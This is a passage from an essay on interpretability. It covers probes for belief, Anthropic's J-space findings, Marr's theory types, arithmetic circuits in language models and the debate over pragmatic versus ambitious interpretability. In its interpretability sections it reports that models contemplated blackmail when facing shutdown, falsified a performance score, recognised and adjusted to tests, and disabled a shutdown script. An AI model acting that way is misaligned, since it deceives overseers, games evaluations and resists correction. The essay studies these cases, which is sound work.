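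This matters for lie detection, because lying involves saying what one doesn't believe. Some researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described the result as a model's belief. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that these probes generalised badly, and that a belief has to guide behaviour as well as carry information. In later work, the two philosophers argue that a state can be more or less belief-like, depending on how well it meets several requirements. This view seems to fit the edited model better, since the model used its new "fact" in some contexts but not others.

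### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take a similarly graded approach to understanding, which they think consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three levels and match each to a kind of mechanism:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing, as the bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts. It can be fixed, like a stored fact about Marie Curie, or updated as things change, like Othello-GPT's board.
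- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a procedure that unifies them. Their example is the network that stopped memorising sums and learned the Clock algorithm.

A pocket calculator also uses one procedure for every sum, and few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its own procedure and used it to replace memorised cases. That reply would make understanding depend partly on how a mechanism arose, which a circuit diagram doesn't show.

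They also warn that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms, including memorised text, crude shortcuts and general procedures, which often run at the same time. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to its subject matter can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. On this account, a model can have a mechanism for understanding something and still answer without relying on it, so a good answer alone doesn't show understanding.

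### What Anthropic found in the J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude models have a small set of internal states with a special role in reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for states that a model could put into words. They calculated how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations, at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

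scores = W × J × h

h is the activation at that layer, J is the average effect of changing it, and W is the set of weights that normally turns final activations into logits. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. The team uses the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

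One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this direction for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The team then tested whether the J-space matters more than other states that carry the same information. They located the unspoken concept by a separate method and split its activity into parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

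Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said "French" when asked to name the passage's language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model seems to use different representations of the passage's language for different tasks. If so, there is no single answer to whether it thinks the passage is in French.

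These experiments support a functional description well. The method selects states for their influence on words, which partly explains why models can report them, but not why they play a role in silent reasoning. The swaps also support a representational description, if we judge representation by use, because replacing "spider" with "ant" has the consequences that a change of animal should have.

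The case for beliefs and intentions is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the J-space as a bag of concepts. The method can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how they fit together. Chalmers found the same gap in feature lists. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. "Blackmail" appeared in the J-space, although this model never attempted blackmail in the unmodified test. The word could reflect a plan, a temptation or just an accurate reading of the situation.

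"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. This is better evidence of something belief-like, because the state affected behaviour roughly as a suspicion of being tested would.

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. But "access" here means availability for report and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and Anthropic states that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious.

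### Are these descriptions only a gloss?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that talk of representation explains anything. The weights and activations already determine every output, so "spider" may be only a convenient label for a direction. Egan, who thinks the mathematical function provides the explanation, calls such contents a gloss. Patricia and Paul Churchland go further and regard belief and desire as crude categories that a mature science might replace.

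Chalmers concedes that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better. He replies that such a description may be too complicated for people to follow, doesn't explain why the system acted, and can miss generalisations. The first point is about human limits, but the others are about what the explanation contains. In Othello-GPT, anyone who knows what a direction represents can use the rules of the game to work out which moves will become legal after an edit, without calculating anything from the weights.

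Cognitive descriptions of a model can also lead to successful predictions when nobody has looked inside it. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a puzzle about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to take into account that the person could see the popcorn. This might mean that language models can't represent beliefs, or that they fail to infer what people can see through a transparent bag. Pi and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2025 by explicitly stating what people could see in such cases, and many of the errors disappeared.

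The sceptic is still right that a representation's content doesn't itself cause anything in the network. A direction affects later layers through its numerical values, and would do so even if it corresponded to nothing outside the network. Content is more useful for explaining why the outputs are correct, because correctness depends on how those values relate to something outside the network, such as a game or an animal. Marr's theory of stereo vision needed facts about surfaces for the same reason.

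Some cognitive descriptions only repeat what we can already see. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space, and Anthropic wrote that this "reveals its intentions". The falsified file already showed that the model was manipulating the score. Calling the state an intention would tell us more if it helped us predict what the model would do in a different situation, such as one where the model could raise the score just as easily by improving the system.

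## Whether every ability of a network has a compact theory

Explanations in terms of beliefs and intentions are appealing partly because they are short. The Clock algorithm for modular addition can also be described in a few lines. But a network could have abilities with no short description in terms of beliefs, algorithms or parts. Marr raised this possibility about brains and computer programs in 1977.

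### Marr's two types of theory

In Marr's terms, a problem has a Type 1 theory if one can state what a system should compute, and why, separately from the algorithms that compute it. The Fourier transform is the standard example. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes acting at once solve it, and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

Marr's main example of a likely Type 2 problem was predicting how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids that twists into a particular shape under many influences. Only a few of these matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some influences, so it will fail if most of them are decisive at some point. The most promising work at the time simulated the chain in detail until it settled.

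Marr warned that nobody can be sure a problem lacks a compact theory, which he called a Type 1 theory, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A large program that works may even obscure such a theory by burying a few crucial decisions under many small administrative ones.

Marr also saw a danger in theories that are too neat. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two visual textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. But Julesz found textures that differ in these statistics and still look alike. Marr preferred a messier account, in which several processes group the marks in an image. He suspected that an elegant theory of English syntax might likewise only approximate what speakers do.

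In a footnote, Marr added that the two types lie on a spectrum. Physicists can usually calculate electrical forces while ignoring gravity, because the two hardly affect each other. In protein folding, however, several influences matter about equally. A problem's place on the spectrum therefore depends on how much one can ignore and still get the right answer.

### What AlphaFold settled about folding

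In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It's a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, trained on known structures. It predicts a new protein's shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other species.

AlphaFold showed that people can predict a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It didn't provide a theory of folding, because it outputs the final shape and not the route the chain takes to reach it. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tried to extract folding routes from several structure-prediction programs and found that the routes matched experimental data poorly.

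Biochemists already had a compact statement of the outcome in Christian Anfinsen's proposal that a protein normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Like "take the opponent's king" in chess, this states a goal but not how to reach it. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could judge the quality of a proposed shape without the similar sequences it normally uses, which suggests that it had learned an approximate rule for energy. If so, the network might contain part of a more compact theory, which someone would still have to find. AlphaFold's accuracy doesn't show whether such a theory exists.

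### Systems that almost come apart

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had given a more exact account of when one can ignore interactions. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through summary quantities, such as their averages.

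Simon's example was heat in a building. Suppose four cubicles stand in a row, with a thin partition within each pair and a thick wall between the pairs. They start at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. The first pair soon settles near 15 degrees and the second near 35, and over many hours both approach 25. Predicting the slow change requires only the two averages. If the wall were as thin as the partitions, it would require all four temperatures.

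Simon also argued that evolution favours such systems because it can build them from parts that are already stable. He compared two watchmakers who lose any unfinished assembly when a customer interrupts. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, a watchmaker who must fit 1,000 pieces in one go will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. One who builds stable units of ten pieces will finish each unit about 90% of the time. This argument applies less well to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't lose unfinished parts to interruptions.

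The usual way to explain a system is to match simpler operations to its parts, which works if the system is at least nearly decomposable. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson thought this strategy might not work for connectionist networks, because a single unit may perform no recognisable step of the task, and the behaviour may depend almost entirely on how the units are connected.

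Later research has partly answered this worry. The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small perform a recognisable step, and researchers could change the signal that reaches them without tracking the whole network. But the Backup heads respond when researchers remove the Name Movers, so the separation is only approximate. A network may also be nearly decomposable for one ability and not for another.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

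*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for an ability without a compact algorithm. The paper examines how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers accounted for 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the right answer. The heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

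For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose there were two more, hypothetical neurons, one that raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 and one that raises the scores of numbers from 120 to 160. None of the three could do the subtraction alone, but 158 is the only number whose score all three would raise.

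Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule, such as rules about the size of a number or its remainder after division. They then tested whether the rules matter where they should:

- Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule. On other problems the loss was usually smaller.
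- Switching off neurons whose rules fit a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less total support, because some did not respond when they should have or boosted the right number too weakly.

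This is far from memorising every answer. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, which allows about half a million addition problems, many more than the neurons involved. The rules also don't look like a method that a person could write down and apply to any pair of numbers. In Pythia-6.9B, they accumulated gradually during training and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage the team examined, so the model doesn't seem to have used some other method first.

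Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found that a small set of neurons in the late layers mattered for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in code or words but failed on the symbols, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying those of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

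The recovery rate may be high partly because the researchers transferred a finished answer along with the process that produces it. A probe can already read the answer from the model's activations at about the layer where the copying starts. The neurons' rules were only partly stable across the three formats. On average, 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three, though the classifications overlapped much more than chance would predict.

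Evidence that a network uses heuristics doesn't exclude a more exact method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested which of several candidate explanations best predicted how models compare quantities. The results favour heuristics, but the paper acknowledges that its methods can't rule out exact computation and that a model may use both.

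### A compact account of nearly the same models

Four months after Nikankin and colleagues published their study, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with a slightly newer Llama model, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its place on a line, which gives its size, and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, since 7, 17 and 27 share a position on it. They call this combination of line and circles a helix.

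To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it with the wrong first number and inserted the activations for the right one. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the right answer's score by 8.34 logits. Inserting only the part of the activations that the helix describes raised the score by 7.21 logits, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect.

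They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock. But they couldn't isolate the calculation in the second step, which is where the Clock differs from the Pizza. The evidence supports a compact account of how the models represent numbers and where they add them, but it doesn't establish how they add them.

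The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to an important neuron as a sum of waves that depend on the first number, the second number and their total, plus a linear trend. A neuron dominated by a wave in the total would seem to follow a rule about the answer's last digit if the wave's period were 10, and a rule about its size if the period were 100. So at least some of the heuristics may be parts of one scheme, seen one neuron at a time. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose categories that people recognise, which makes it easier to miss a pattern that spans many neurons. Anthropic's account of addition also combines rough size with the last digit.

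The rules are still real, but the fitted waves miss something, since replacing the neurons' inputs with them preserved only about 75% of the performance. The helix also did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations when the model had to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5 and round down. Arithmetic therefore seems to fall between Marr's two types, with addition closer to Type 1 than multiplication or division.

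Modular addition in small networks is still the clearest case of an ability with a compact theory, but those networks had only one task to learn. Othello-GPT also had only one task, yet it uses many local rules, so a narrow task doesn't guarantee a compact method.

These results also show a limit to what we can learn from legible neurons, such as those Cammarata describes. Most of the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study were legible, but reading them produced a list of thousands of rules without settling whether the list had a shorter description.

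### Is the training recipe the compact theory?

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested looking for the short description in how a network is built and trained. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they pointed out that a programmer can specify a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the information it has learned about objects is spread over millions of weights. They argued that such a network is much easier to understand through its architecture, objective and learning rule than through its trained weights, and that the same may be true of brains.

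This is an attractive account of where abilities come from, and it also explains some differences between networks. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant in a small transformer, that single change to the training recipe led the network to learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm.

GPT-2 small was trained to predict the next token, both when it finishes a particular sentence with "Mary" and when it chooses the wrong name after a second mention of "Mary". The training therefore can't explain why the two answers differ, but the description of the Name Mover heads and the heads that direct them can.

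If the recipe also included the training data, the random starting weights and the order of the examples, it would determine every answer. But it would no longer be compact, and in most cases the only way to derive an answer from it would be to train the model again, much like simulating a protein until it settles. Even a short recipe can have consequences that nobody can work out without carrying it out.

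The recipe also can't explain differences between networks that share it. Schiffman's networks learned modular addition with different frequencies, so an explanation of why one uses a frequency of 14 has to refer to its starting weights or some other accident of training. Lillicrap and Kording's proposal therefore explains what all networks trained in a certain way have in common, but we still need a separate account of how one of them produces a particular answer.

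### Should researchers still aim for complete explanations?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that an explanation of one in terms of its smallest parts is unlikely to be short enough for people to grasp. They recommend working from the top down instead, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty.

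This is a good argument against beginning with single neurons, but not against mechanisms. On Craver's account, a mechanism's parts can be any size, so a weather front can be a part just as a water molecule can. If researchers find a direction in a model's activations that represents honesty, change it, and observe what the model does, they are investigating its causal role. They could then ask what produces that activity and which later components use it. But starting from the top doesn't show whether such large parts interact simply enough for an explanation, which is the question Simon's definition raises.

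In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on a concrete test task and trying the simplest methods first. They consider complete reverse engineering far out of reach, though they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

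One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a network's activations, but it was unclear what a better score meant. The team had also predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. They still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

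Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to find a circuit to do this, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler method.

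In another case, DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The researchers answered a practical question about the model's behaviour without explaining the network's internals.

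Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Future systems may also differ greatly from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

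Gao's evidence of progress comes from sparse models, which are trained so that each part connects to few others. The heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while the sparse models' circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity have about half a dozen channels and neurons. But as Gao acknowledges, these are new models built to be interpretable. They show that a compact solution exists, which makes them how-possibly models, or accounts of how an ordinary network might produce the behaviour. Gao expects researchers can extend the method to existing models.

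Gao also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. One commenter on the essay argued that complete understanding is unattainable, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Another asked whether there might be a good explanation of a network for each small region of its data but none for all of it. Together, those local explanations would be a Type 2 theory in Marr's sense, though each could still be correct.

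*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if pragmatic researchers judge work on a model's internals only by whether it beats methods that take fewer resources, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it explained little. Understanding can also be useful in ways that a test task wouldn't measure. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts notes that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another family of models.

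The pragmatic team's results are good evidence about how to spend the next few years, but weak evidence about whether compact theories exist. A method can succeed without one, as AlphaFold did. Marr's warning also applies to the failures, since several years without a complete explanation don't show that none exists. Ambitious research makes most sense for abilities that already show signs of a simple structure, such as addition, and is unlikely to succeed for everything a large model does.

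### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), Bence Ölveczky recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases he could trace signals from one group of cells to the next and break a complex computation into a sequence of simpler ones. The cortex was much harder to understand this way, and Ölveczky suggests that complex behaviours may require a new idea of what counts as understanding. On Marr's spectrum, the retina is near one end and much of the cortex is perhaps near the other.

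Artificial networks compute, since every step they take is a calculation that engineers specified. Some neuroscientists and philosophers question whether brains compute at all, as in a debate that The Transmitter published as *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026). Neuroscientists are also divided over whether large AI models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Such a model would be much easier to experiment on than a brain, since researchers could record and change every unit in it, but they would still have to explain how the model makes its predictions and then show that the brain does the same thing.
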